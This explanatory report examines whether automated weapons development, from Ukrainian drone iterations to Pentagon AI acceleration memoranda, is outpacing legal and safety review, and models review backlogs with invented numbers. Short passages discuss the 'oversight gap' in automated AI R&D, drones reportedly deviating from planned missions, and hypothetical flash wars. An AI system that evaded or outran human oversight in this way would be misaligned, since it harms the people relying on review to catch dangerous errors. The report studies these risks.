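# Automated weapons development and the limits of human review

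## What does it mean for weapons development to outrun human judgement?

Weapons development turns a military need into equipment that troops can use, and modifies that equipment once they have it. A growing share of the work is software. Engineers write a weapon's targeting functions as code, test them in simulation and send new versions to weapons already in service, so a change that once required a new model of the weapon may now need only a software update. The test engineers, safety officials and military lawyers who check weapons before troops use them still have to watch trials, read reports and reach a view, and they work at much the same speed as before. The worry is that developers will change weapons so much faster than these people can review them that armed forces end up with weapons nobody in authority has properly judged.

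Armies already have reason to want frequent updates to their weapons' targeting software. At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts discussed a scenario in which enemy crews put tyres on their tanks, and the sensors on friendly weapons stopped recognising the tanks as military targets. A software update would fix the problem until the enemy tried another disguise. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, published by the Lieber Institute, describes the discussion. Its authors, Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough of the US Army, think forces will sometimes need such updates within hours, and they ask at what point an update calls for a new legal review.

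The question is hard to answer because lawyers developed their review methods for weapons that did not change. An army that approved a rifle or a missile took that same weapon to war, and a barristers' blog post, Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it*, uses this point to explain why software is difficult. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, add that a reviewer ordinarily assesses a weapon at one defined point and everyone then relies on that assessment, while developers keep retraining and modifying an AI system throughout its service. Safety reviews work in a similar way. Under a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, the armed services do not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the announcement republished by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as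 *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If a system were updated weekly, someone would have to decide about fifty times a year whether a change was material.

### From a need to a fielded weapon

The development pipeline runs from identifying a need through design, simulation, testing, production and fielding to later updates. Cycle time is the time between identifying a need or flaw and fielding a weapon or update that addresses it. Human review means any point at which a person with authority can test, question, delay or stop a weapon or update before troops receive it. The HX-2, a strike drone from the German company Helsing, illustrates the kinds of decisions people make during development, though much of the public information about it comes from the company.

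Somebody must first decide that a problem warrants a weapon and what the weapon must do. Helsing's co-founder Gundbert Scherf described the aim as giving Ukraine an autonomous capability with a reach of 40 to 100 kilometres, according to Fiorenza's *HX-2 qualification imminent*. Designers then choose which functions to leave to software. Helsing claims on its product page, *HX-2*, that the drone can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a signal, which protects it from jamming. Leaving these functions to software settles a good deal in advance, since an operator who has lost the link cannot call the drone back.

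Engineers decide which conditions to simulate and when a simulated result is good enough to trust. Helsing's co-chief executive Niklas Köhler has said that the company destroyed an average of 30 drones a week for about two years, or roughly 3,000 in total. But according to UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*, those flights served largely to supply data for the simulations that explain the pace of the work. The risk is that the simulations cover too narrow a range of conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

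Testing involves people who do not work for the manufacturer. In 2025 a technical centre of the German armed forces was testing the HX-2. The armed forces' leadership had said it would use the results of comprehensive trials to decide on larger purchases of such drones, according to the defence publisher Janes. Ukraine put the drone through its own qualification process.

The formal approvals come next. The Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons covers four of them: authority to operate, use of the radio spectrum, weapons safety and the weapons legal review. In the legal review, a state checks that it can use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to conduct this review. Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this is one of the few rules of humanitarian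 law that apply in peacetime as well as in war. Goussac and Liivoja point out that the United States and Israel have not joined the protocol but conduct such reviews under national policy.

Once a factory has built the weapon, commanders decide which units get it and set limits on its use. Before each launch, people can set what an HX-2 drone may engage and where, according to The War Zone's *AI-Enabled HX-2 Kamikaze Drones Now In Production For Ukraine*. Trials can also continue at this stage. A photograph in DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) shows Ukrainian soldiers testing the drone near Pokrovsk in March 2026.

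Helsing can update the drone's software wirelessly after it is fielded. The technology does not require anyone to review these updates, so an institution has to add that requirement. In September 2026 the Pentagon adopted a software policy that favours continuous work over separate development phases and connects operational testing to the automated systems that deliver new code, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. Under such a policy, development no longer has an end point at which someone could inspect a finished product.

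### Autonomous weapons and automated development

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. This definition follows the wording of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, and is based on what the weapon does, not how it looks. The Turkish news outlet Anews explains that the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when or where. In automated development, by contrast, machines help to design, test or build a weapon, which may be of any kind.

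Israel's Harpy, a drone that detects enemy radars and destroys them by homing in on their signals, shows autonomy without what people would now call automated development. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* dates it to the early 1990s and considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Simmons-Edler and colleagues put its deployment in the late 1980s. Either way, it is decades older than today's AI, and its simple tracking functions made it predictable. Critics complain that the Pentagon's definition is so broad that it also covers naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

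The reverse case is a weapon that a soldier aims and fires by hand but that runs software partly written by an AI system. Under Pentagon rules described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security. These rules apply whether or not the finished weapon can select a target. A treaty against autonomous weapons could therefore leave automated development untouched, and slower development would not affect autonomous weapons already in service.

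### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military AI usually describe a person's control over an attack with the image of a loop of decisions, and they use the image inconsistently. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, applies "human-in-the-loop" to operators who can override a weapon's autonomous functions. Many others would call that "on the loop". The terms have fixed meanings from here on:

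- **In the loop:** the weapon attacks only a target, or a specific group of targets, that a person has selected or approved.
- **On the loop:** the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person supervises and has the time and means to stop it.
- **Out of the loop:** the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself and no person can intervene in time.

A weapon is autonomous if a person is on the loop or out of it. Helsing promises that an operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. Under these definitions, the promise covers both a drone that needs permission to attack (in the loop) and one that does not (on the loop).

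In one difficult hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person approved the attack on the formation, but it is unclear whether that approval covers individual tanks that the drones find among the trees and that supposedly belonged to the formation.

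There is also disagreement about whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous weapon, partly because some definitions require more than others. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes full autonomy as a machine's ability to take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike it. According to the paper, no one has fielded a drone that can do all this, and Russia's V2U has come closest. Yet the paper later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The Harpy would not meet the CSIS planning requirement, but it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition, which covers only selecting and engaging targets.

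The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a human's role at the moment of attack, not whether humans review the weapon during development. A pilot may approve every target while flying a drone whose latest software no reviewer has seen.

### Dual-use technology, arms races and crises

Dual-use technology serves civilian and military purposes, so civilian progress also advances weapons. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian computer scientist, started Petcube, which sells cameras that let owners watch their pets and toss them treats. After Russia's invasion in 2022 he turned to drones, and his firm The Fourth Law now makes one whose onboard camera and computer steer it through the last 500 metres of an attack, as NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported. The software also has civilian origins. Most of the algorithms that guide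 Ukrainian drones on their final approach derive from free open-source models, the CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025). Ukrainian developers retrain them on classified battle data, often for one sector of the front and one type of drone.

In an arms race, each side develops or builds up weapons in response to the other. Dual-use technology can feed an arms race because a government knows that its rival can draw on the same civilian advances but cannot easily see how much use the rival has made of them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that policymakers who are unsure what military AI can do may overestimate it because they fear investing too little, and that the rival may then respond with its own spending. But governments can have reason to invest even when they don't overestimate the technology. Ukrainian officers and manufacturers told CSIS that autonomous navigation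 raises the share of drone strikes that reach their target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Those figures come from interviews with people who use and sell the technology, but an enemy would find even a much smaller gain hard to ignore.

Crisis escalation is the growth of an incident or dispute into wider or more violent conflict. Dual-use technology affects it through the behaviour of the weapons that states build from that technology. In an example from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, an AI-powered weapon patrolling a tense border misclassifies warning shots as an attack and returns fire or recommends doing so. The extreme case is a flash war, a hypothetical conflict in which automated systems react to one another and escalate the fighting faster than people can intervene. A border incident can get out of hand even between states whose arsenals have not changed in years,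 while states in an arms race can compete for decades without firing at each other.

### A claim in four links

The worry about development outrunning judgement is easier to assess as a chain:

1. Weapons development speeds up, so cycle times fall.
2. Human review does not keep pace.
3. Rivalry stops anyone from waiting until review has caught up.
4. States field weapons, or use them, in ways that the people directing them would have rejected with more time.

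Each link can fail even if the others hold. For instance, faster tools do not always shorten the cycle time. Helsing can update an HX-2 wirelessly, but the company had to wreck thousands of drones to reach that point, and a targeting update does not help a unit that is waiting for drones.

McKee and Colclough write in the Lieber Institute article that the US Army's centralised review process "cannot possibly keep pace" with innovation at the front. They mainly blame the routing of decisions through one headquarters office, and they would let lawyers in the field do more of the work. If they are right, review could speed up a good deal without anybody thinking faster. Some updates may also need no new legal opinion. Under Army policy, a substantial change to a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the old opinion, and teaching a drone to recognise a tank under a pile of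 tyres arguably changes neither. McKee and Colclough leave that question to the Army.

Azhnyuk argued to NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions in microseconds while Ukraine insists on human control that takes minutes, hours or days, Ukraine will lose and then have no chance to debate the ethics. He sells AI drones, and his own drone still leaves the choice of target to the pilot. His argument is also about speed in combat, not speed in development. Whether delaying a weapon by a week for legal review puts a military at a disadvantage depends on how quickly the enemy adapts, which varies. According to CSIS, adversaries can copy drone hardware within weeks, but encryption slows the copying of software considerably. Rivals might also agree to wait, although the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who negotiate on autonomous weapons in Geneva, agreed in November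 2026 only to two more years of talks.

The last link is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what people would have decided in circumstances that never arose. A commander with an extra month might well have approved the same update. Armed forces can also choose not to use all the autonomy a weapon has. Just Security recounts that the American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each engagement, so crews ran the weapon with more human control than it technically needs. Outsiders also often cannot establish what happened in an attack. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, without a data link to an operator, against retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted as a fully autonomous weapon, but its manufacturer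 disputes this. Without knowing whether a person chose those targets, nobody can tell whether a person with more time would have refused them.

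## How fast can weapons now be designed, built and changed?

The argument starts from the claim that weapons development is speeding up. The best evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where both sides change cheap drones within weeks or months. The evidence from the United States and China is weaker. American officials have set very short deadlines, but these are goals, not measurements, and the Chinese figures concern small purchases and a single machine part. A new airframe or production line still takes several months to a few years.

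### How a complaint from the front becomes a new drone

Ukrainian drone operators report problems from the front, and the manufacturer redesigns the drone, rebuilds it and sends it back, according to the Kyiv Independent. Earlier in the process, officials identify needs with military units, support developers with grants and advice, and get the result into combat quickly for testing. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Ukraine Building Drone Industry Under Fire* reports that the whole process takes a matter of weeks. Daily Pioneer's *How Ukraine’s front line became a laboratory for drone innovation* describes soldiers of the 127th Brigade who make their own interceptors (drones that destroy other drones in flight) and adjust them at night while they wait for the next Russian attack.

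Much of the time saved comes from merging stages that a peacetime programme keeps apart. The first combat flight also serves as the trial, and an operator who can talk directly to an engineer does not need to write a formal requirement. The products are also simple. Bohdan Krotevych, a former chief of staff of Ukraine's Azov Brigade quoted by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), says the drones are no revolution in physics or materials, only in "application, scaling, and adaptability". These conditions limit how far other countries can copy the pace. A country at peace cannot test its drones against an enemy's jammers every night. A failed trial also costs little with the cheapest Ukrainian drones, which are $400 each, but a great deal with an aircraft or a cruise missile.

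Early in 2026 CEPA reported that analysts put the development cycle at "just a few weeks". *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, reports that a new battlefield technology lasted about seven months before being replaced in 2022, five or six months in 2023, three or four months in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. The article does not explain how the figures were measured, so the trend is more believable than the exact values.

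These figures also describe how long a technology stays useful, which is different from cycle time. A delay shortens the useful life of some weapons more than others. Suppose Ukraine writes an update to defeat a Russian jammer that Russia will replace in six weeks anyway. If the update takes four weeks to reach the troops, it helps them for two weeks, and another week of testing would halve that. With a new kind of weapon, the enemy usually starts working on a countermeasure only after meeting it in combat, so a week's delay postpones its first use by a week but need not shorten its useful life.

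Approval has sometimes been slower than the technology. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs Dignitas Ukraine, a charity that supplies the army with technology, told The Strategist that her group invented a mobile drone-repair workshop in early 2023 and then waited nine months for certification, even though it had written the certification criteria itself. A typical battlefield technology of that year would have become obsolete in less time. In the first eight months of 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry certified 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment and approved them for purchase, an average of more than six a day, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). The total does not show how long each approval took or how closely anyone examined the models.

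### One antenna and the jammers it had to beat

The history of Russia's Geran drone provides dates against which to check these estimates. The Geran is Russia's version of the Shahed, an Iranian drone that flies hundreds of miles and explodes on its target. It navigates by satellite, so Ukrainian jammers can send it off course by drowning out the satellite signals or imitating them. Russia's main answer is an antenna made of several elements, which together can cancel interference from several directions. Four elements can cope with three sources of interference, and eight can cope with seven. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces this contest between jammers and antennas.

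| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Russia swaps the Iranian antenna for a Russian one, also with four elements |
| February to May 2024 | Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Gerans climbs from 77 to 97 per cent |
| Later in 2024 | What appears to be a Russian technical report blames the layout of a newer eight-element antenna and recommends a circle |
| By January 2025 | Gerans fly with a circular antenna from China |
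| By March 2025 | A Chinese version with 16 elements appears |
| About June 2025 | Another Chinese version arranges 16 elements in a square |
| End of 2025 | Gerans from the factory in Izhevsk carry a Russian antenna with 16 elements |
| Early 2026 | A Ukrainian Air Force official claims that electronic warfare neutralises nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks |

CSIS cannot establish whether the Geran ever carried the faulty eight-element antenna or only other Russian weapons did. The interception rate is a rough guide to jamming, because Ukraine also stops these drones with guns, missiles and interceptors. But the last row suggests that Ukraine's jammers kept up, because jamming still defeated close to half of the attack on some nights after Russia had gone from four antenna elements to 16.

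CSIS describes the Russian cycle as "measured in weeks rather than years", but the dated steps are months apart. About eight months passed between Ukraine's best month in 2024 and the first sighting of the circular antenna, and the next two versions followed after roughly two and three months. These gaps show how often new versions appeared, not how long each took to develop, because engineers can work on several at once. Two Russian factories were drawing on Russian and Chinese suppliers in parallel, so a new antenna could have appeared every two or three months even if each one took half a year to develop.

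The modem on Russia's Geran drones shows how long a single change can take. In November 2023 a Geran flew with a mobile-phone modem, in a 3D-printed box, taped to its tail alongside a power bank. Ukrainian analysts thought it transmitted the drone's position, so that the Russians could see where drones disappeared and route later ones around the air defences there. A standard version was flying by early 2025. Almost all Gerans had it by June of that year, still taped to the outside, and by the end of the year engineers had fitted it inside the body. Whether this was fast depends on whether one measures to the first improvised modem, which may have taken a few days' work, or to its use across almost the whole fleet, which took over a year and a half. Other experiments never became standard equipment, such as the Starlink satellite terminal on a Geran that came down in September 2024.

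### Millions of drones, and an unknown number that choose their targets

Ukraine's drone production totals come from officials and soldiers, and they do not all count the same thing. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, gives a reported production capacity of nearly five million drones in 2025. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Yegor Firsov, a former member of parliament now serving in the army, told an interviewer that Ukraine planned to make eight or nine million FPV drones in 2026. His estimate covers only these small drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera, and leaves out bombers and interceptors. According to Just Security, Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000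 interceptors a day by early 2026.

The purchasing figures are narrower but come closer to the number of drones that troops actually received. On 11 October 2026 the defence ministry said that its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, and had ordered 5.5 times as many. The title of the Kyiv Independent's report, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026), is wrong because the ministry was counting deliveries to one agency, not production, and because 3.7 times as many is an increase of 270 per cent. Deliveries to the agency could also rise faster than national output if it took over purchases that army units and volunteers used to make. The agency awarded drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to ministry figures in Hodunova's *Ukrainian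 drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (2026).

If the production claims are roughly right, Ukraine doubled its output in about a year. But making more drones can conflict with changing them faster. A manufacturer with parts in stock for 100,000 drones has a reason to put off a redesign. An army that buys from hundreds of small workshops gets new ideas quickly, but by 2025 this approach had left Ukraine with what The Strategist calls a zoo of incompatible systems. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told the site that the real competition was now over scale and that innovation was no longer decisive.

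It is much harder to say how many of these drones select their own targets. Vision of Humanity quotes Yuriy Myronenko, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister, saying that autonomous systems are "partially implemented" in some devices, which could mean one model or dozens. The same article describes the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that can recognise 64 categories of Russian military equipment and strike after losing its radio or satellite signal. Whether it then counts as an autonomous weapon depends on who chose the target. A person was in the loop if the operator marked a tank before the link failed and the drone finished the approach, but not if the drone picked the tank itself after losing the link.

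According to the article, seven Russian V2U drones reportedly left their planned mission in May 2025, circled together and then made coordinated attacks on vehicles and civilians. An observer on the ground could not tell whether the drones had coordinated autonomously or followed a preprogrammed routine. So the evidence shows that Russia and Ukraine both have drones in service with some autonomous targeting, but not that most of the millions of drones have it. Ukraine's most numerous type, the FPV drone, normally has a pilot.

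### American deadlines

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, to speed up its use of AI. In a memorandum, he told officials to measure cycle time and treat it as decisive, and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He also listed testing and certification among the areas where they should remove obstacles.

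Open Arsenal is one of seven projects that Hegseth wants to set the pace for everyone else. It aims to turn technical intelligence (information about an enemy's equipment) into new American capabilities more quickly, "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". The memorandum does not define a weapon or specify when the hours start and end. If intelligence officers capture details of a new enemy radar, programmers might adapt an existing jammer's software to it by the next day. A new missile would take longer because workers would have to make the parts, fill the warhead and ship the missile.

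Each of the seven projects had to give a first demonstration within six months, by early July 2026, and to report progress every month. A successful demonstration would show that a hand-picked team can do the job once, with senior officials watching. Working at that speed routinely is harder, and better evidence of it would be the cycle-time figures that the memorandum requires project leaders to send to the deputy secretary, since these would also cover ordinary months.

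Another target is to make the latest commercial AI models deployable within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange this with suppliers, and the department must treat it as a primary criterion when it buys models. Much of the effect will be on office work and planning, because one of the seven projects gives such models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. But another project uses AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. If such a system relies on a commercial model, its central component could change several times a year under the 30-day rule while the rest stays the same.

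The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is at an earlier stage. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a four-star headquarters that would bring together the armed services' scattered drone programmes. A 30 November memorandum sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operational capability and calls for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

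How much money the command will control is undecided. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains that the president can create a command himself, but that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need an act of Congress. Until then, most of the money for buying weapons stays with the army, navy and air force. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would set up a very similar command with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. In October, only the Senate's version of the bill included that provision. The November memorandum says that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has.

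Even an accelerated US Army programme for vehicles may take close to two years. On 1 October 2026 the acting secretary of the army ordered accelerated fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and machines for breaching obstacles, among other equipment. The target is fiscal year 2028, which ends in September 2028.

### Chinese purchases and the three-minute bearing

Less is public about the pace in China, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises some of what it wants to buy. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) concentrates on those concerning command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Most have small budgets and short timelines, often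 three to six months. One asks for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

A six-month deadline in a PLA request shows how soon the PLA wants a product, but not whether a company delivered it on time, whether it worked or whether any unit now uses it. Probasco and colleagues read the short deadlines as a sign of experiments and prototypes, and they found no requests for major weapons systems. Their sample is biased towards small software contracts, because the PLA published these documents partly to attract companies that had never worked for it, and such companies are more likely to win a small software contract than an order for missiles. The sample also excludes classified purchases. The requests have since gone offline and the researchers withheld references to individual documents, so others cannot easily check their interpretation.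 The study is still good evidence that the PLA has taken up quick, cheap experiments with software, much as the Pentagon says it wants to.

There is a reported result for ChatBearing, a system that researchers at Chongqing University built to design rolling bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn smoothly under load. They described it in the Chinese defence engineering journal *Acta Armamentarii*, and the South China Morning Post reported on it in May 2026. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *AI is massively increasing China’s new weapon development speed*, a Mexican university's summary of that report, explains how it works. A language model reads the requirements and plans the task. It uses engineering software to calculate loads and predict how long a bearing will last, picks candidates from a database of thousands, and corrects its own errors. In tests on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors,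 wind turbines and electric cars, design time reportedly fell from several hours to under three minutes, and the bearings weighed less in total.

Designing one component faster may barely shorten the development of a whole weapon, which is the subject of the summary's headline. Suppose a step takes up a share *p* of a project's total time and becomes *s* times faster. The project then takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its former time, a relation that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If choosing a bearing takes three minutes instead of three hours, *s* is 60. If a new helicopter gearbox takes 18 months and choosing bearings accounts for a generous 5 per cent of that, the project would now take about 95.1 per cent of its former time, or a little over 17 months. Even if the software worked instantly, the team would save less than a month. The team would save no time if engineers normally chose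 the bearings while they waited for another part to arrive.

Faster calculation could still shorten development. When a calculation takes three minutes, engineers can repeat it for hundreds of variants and may find a flaw that would otherwise have appeared only in a prototype. Avoiding one failed prototype could save months. The ChatBearing designs were lighter, which suggests some benefit of this sort, but the reported results cover only design times and weights and include no gearbox that reached service sooner. Observatorio Global UDLAP also notes that China keeps sensitive weapons work on networks physically cut off from the internet, where current language models mostly cannot be used. Many experiments of this kind therefore stay in less sensitive research until someone builds a separate, classified AI infrastructure.

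### From a proposed design to a real object

Civilian engineers are starting to hand over longer stretches of design work to AI. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes a language model that redesigned a civilian part by writing design files and testing them in simulation. The model could check a design's geometry any number of times, but it could run only 14 simulations in total. With each design it submitted, it had to predict the results and give its reasons. The limit on simulations shows that when designs can be produced quickly, they have to wait to be simulated, and the best of them would then have to wait to be built. A human reviewer could compare the written predictions with the results to judge whether a successful design came from sound reasoning or luck.

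Design software can be used for purposes its makers never intended. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model for finding new medicines could propose toxic molecules instead. This worried people because the model was an ordinary civilian tool at a company with no weapons programme. The work showed that AI can shorten the search for candidates, which is one step out of many. But the results were computer predictions and nobody made any of the molecules, so the work did not show that anyone could produce them, that they would be as toxic as predicted, or that they could serve as a weapon.

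### What still takes months

Software updates for weapons already in service, such as those Helsing sends wirelessly to the HX-2, avoid most of the physical limits on how fast a weapon can be changed. Almost every other improvement must be manufactured, and then people must learn to use it.

The Geran also shows that changes that go beyond an add-on can take years and disrupt production. Russia wanted a drone that could outrun Ukrainian interceptors. An Iranian version with a jet engine was flying over Ukraine by January 2024, and about a year later Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia was setting up its own production line for a jet version. The new engine roughly doubled the drone's top speed, but the Russian version kept the old airframe, which was too weak for the forces at that speed. Redesigned airframes followed only in 2026, about two years after the first jet version. CSIS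 adds that Russia cut its output of attack drones while it converted production lines to the new models, and in August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia had stopped making the earlier jet drone.

Simulation can catch some of these problems before anyone builds the drone, but engineers need measurements from physical tests to check the simulation. Helsing wrecked its drones largely to collect those measurements. Ukraine collects them in combat, at the risk of sending troops a weapon that fails when they need it.

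Getting materials and parts takes time, however quickly a weapon is designed. When the Izhevsk factory began building Gerans in 2023, it replaced the honeycomb lining of the airframe with foam and the Iranian engine with Chinese copies of a German design, mostly to depend less on foreign components. An AI system could suggest such substitutes in minutes, but the factory would still have to find a supplier, wait for deliveries and check that the drone flew properly with the new parts. Expanding production also takes time. Russia signed its licence deal with Iran in late 2022, and by September 2025 Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia could build up to 2,700 Shahed-type drones a month, according to The Strategist.

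A developer can copy a program onto a million drones at almost no cost, but each drone needs its own warhead, and a plant has to make the explosive filling and handle it safely. Designers often reuse existing warheads. When engineers at Izhevsk wanted a heavier charge, they put two existing ones back to back.

New equipment also needs people who can use it. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, has said that the army must form more interceptor crews and train more operators as well as get better weapons and radars. One likely reason is that most interceptor flights don't bring down a drone. In one month of early 2026, according to CEPA, Ukrainian crews flew about 6,300 interceptor sorties and brought down more than 1,500 drones, or roughly one for every four flights. Doubling the output of interceptors does little for a brigade that has nobody to fly them. The Russians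 have also begun to fit their drones with detectors that let them sense and dodge an approaching interceptor, so even experienced crews have to relearn part of the job.

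## Why does human review fall behind when everything else speeds up?

Once design and production speed up, review becomes the longest part of the cycle, so anyone who wants to save more time has to cut it from review. Faster work also gives the same reviewers more versions to check. Two calculations with invented numbers illustrate how large these effects can be.

### The bottleneck

Suppose a software update takes 100 days to reach the troops, with 80 days of design and building followed by 20 days of review. If new tools make design and building ten times faster, that part takes eight days, review still takes 20, and the cycle falls to 28 days. Review has gone from 20 per cent of the cycle to 71 per cent, although the reviewers work as they did before.

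A programme manager now has much more to gain from shortening review. In the old cycle, cutting ten days of review would have saved 10 per cent of the time, and the manager could have cut the same ten days from design instead. In the new cycle it would save 36 per cent, and there are no longer ten days to cut from design. Orders like Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, which told officials to treat cycle time as decisive, therefore put the most pressure on the people who test and approve weapons.

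Reviewers may need fewer than the 20 days the example assumes. McKee and Colclough's complaint about the US Army's legal reviews mostly concerned the route that requests take through headquarters. If an update spends 15 of the 20 days waiting for someone to open the file and five under examination, the manager could remove the wait and cut the cycle to 13 days with no loss of scrutiny.

The example also assumes that the designers stop work during review. If they start the next version straight away, they can finish one every eight days, though each still takes 28 days to reach the troops. But the reviewers then always have two or three versions to examine at the same time.

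### The workload

A reviewer who works 20 days a month and spends five days on each version can review four a month. If output triples from four versions a month to 12 and each review still takes five days, the queue grows by eight versions a month. After six months, 48 are waiting, and the next to arrive will wait a year. New battlefield technology in Ukraine lasted four to six weeks in early 2025, by The Strategist's estimate, so most versions in such a queue would be useless before anyone looked at them.

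The reviewer could instead divide the month equally and spend 1.67 days on each version. The number of flaws missed would then depend on how quickly review finds them. Suppose one version in ten has a serious flaw, and the chance of finding it after *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/2). Each extra day then uncovers about 39 per cent of the flaws still hidden. The reviewer would find 92 per cent of the flaws with five days per version, and 57 per cent with 1.67 days.

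With four versions a month, the reviewer misses 4 × 0.1 × e^(−2.5), or about 0.033 serious flaws a month, which is one every two and a half years. With 12 versions, the reviewer misses 12 × 0.1 × e^(−0.83), or about 0.52 a month, which is roughly one every two months. Tripling output therefore increases missed flaws about sixteenfold, because there are three times as many versions and the shorter reviews miss 5.3 times as many flaws per version.

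The reviewer also finds about 0.68 flaws a month, up from 0.37. An official who judged the review office by the number of flaws it caught would think it had improved.

The sixteenfold rise depends heavily on some of the assumptions and hardly at all on others:

| Assumption (all numbers invented) | Missed per month, 4 versions | Missed per month, 12 versions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.033 | 0.52 | 16 times |
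| One version in 100 has a serious flaw | 0.0033 | 0.052 | 16 times |
| Review finds flaws more slowly: 1 − e^(−*t*/5) | 0.15 | 0.86 | 6 times |
| Review finds 92 per cent of flaws on the first day and none later | 0.033 | 0.099 | 3 times |
| The 12 versions are a third of the size, with a third of the flaws, and take a third as long to check | 0.033 | 0.033 | None |

The share of flawed versions affects how much anyone should worry, but not the size of the increase. Whether the later days of review were finding flaws matters much more, because cutting those days does little harm if they weren't.

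The last row is the case for small, frequent updates. If developers split the same amount of change into more updates, reviewers have no more work than before and miss no more flaws. Reviewers have more work and miss more flaws when the total amount of change grows. We can't tell from a count of versions, or from a figure like the 1,526 models that Ukraine certified in eight months, whether the total has grown or has only been split into more pieces.

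Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) analyse the same problem in AI research in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check and by raising the stakes of each decision. It can also make overseers less effective, because people who stop doing the hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. The invented example leaves this out, since its reviewer stays equally skilled throughout. Chan and colleagues also list effects that would narrow the gap, such as automation freeing people from routine tasks to do more checking, and AI systems leaving extensive logs of their work. They present all of these as possibilities to measure and do not discuss weapons review.

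### Four ways to deal with the backlog

An organisation in this position can hire reviewers, review each version less, exempt some versions or automate part of the checking.

Three reviewers could give all 12 versions five days of review each. They would still miss three times as many flaws as before, about 0.1 a month, because there are three times as many versions. To keep missed flaws at 0.033 a month, each version would need 7.2 days of review, which would take more than four reviewers. Hiring is also slow, because weapons lawyers and test engineers need years of experience and the companies whose work they check compete for the same engineers.

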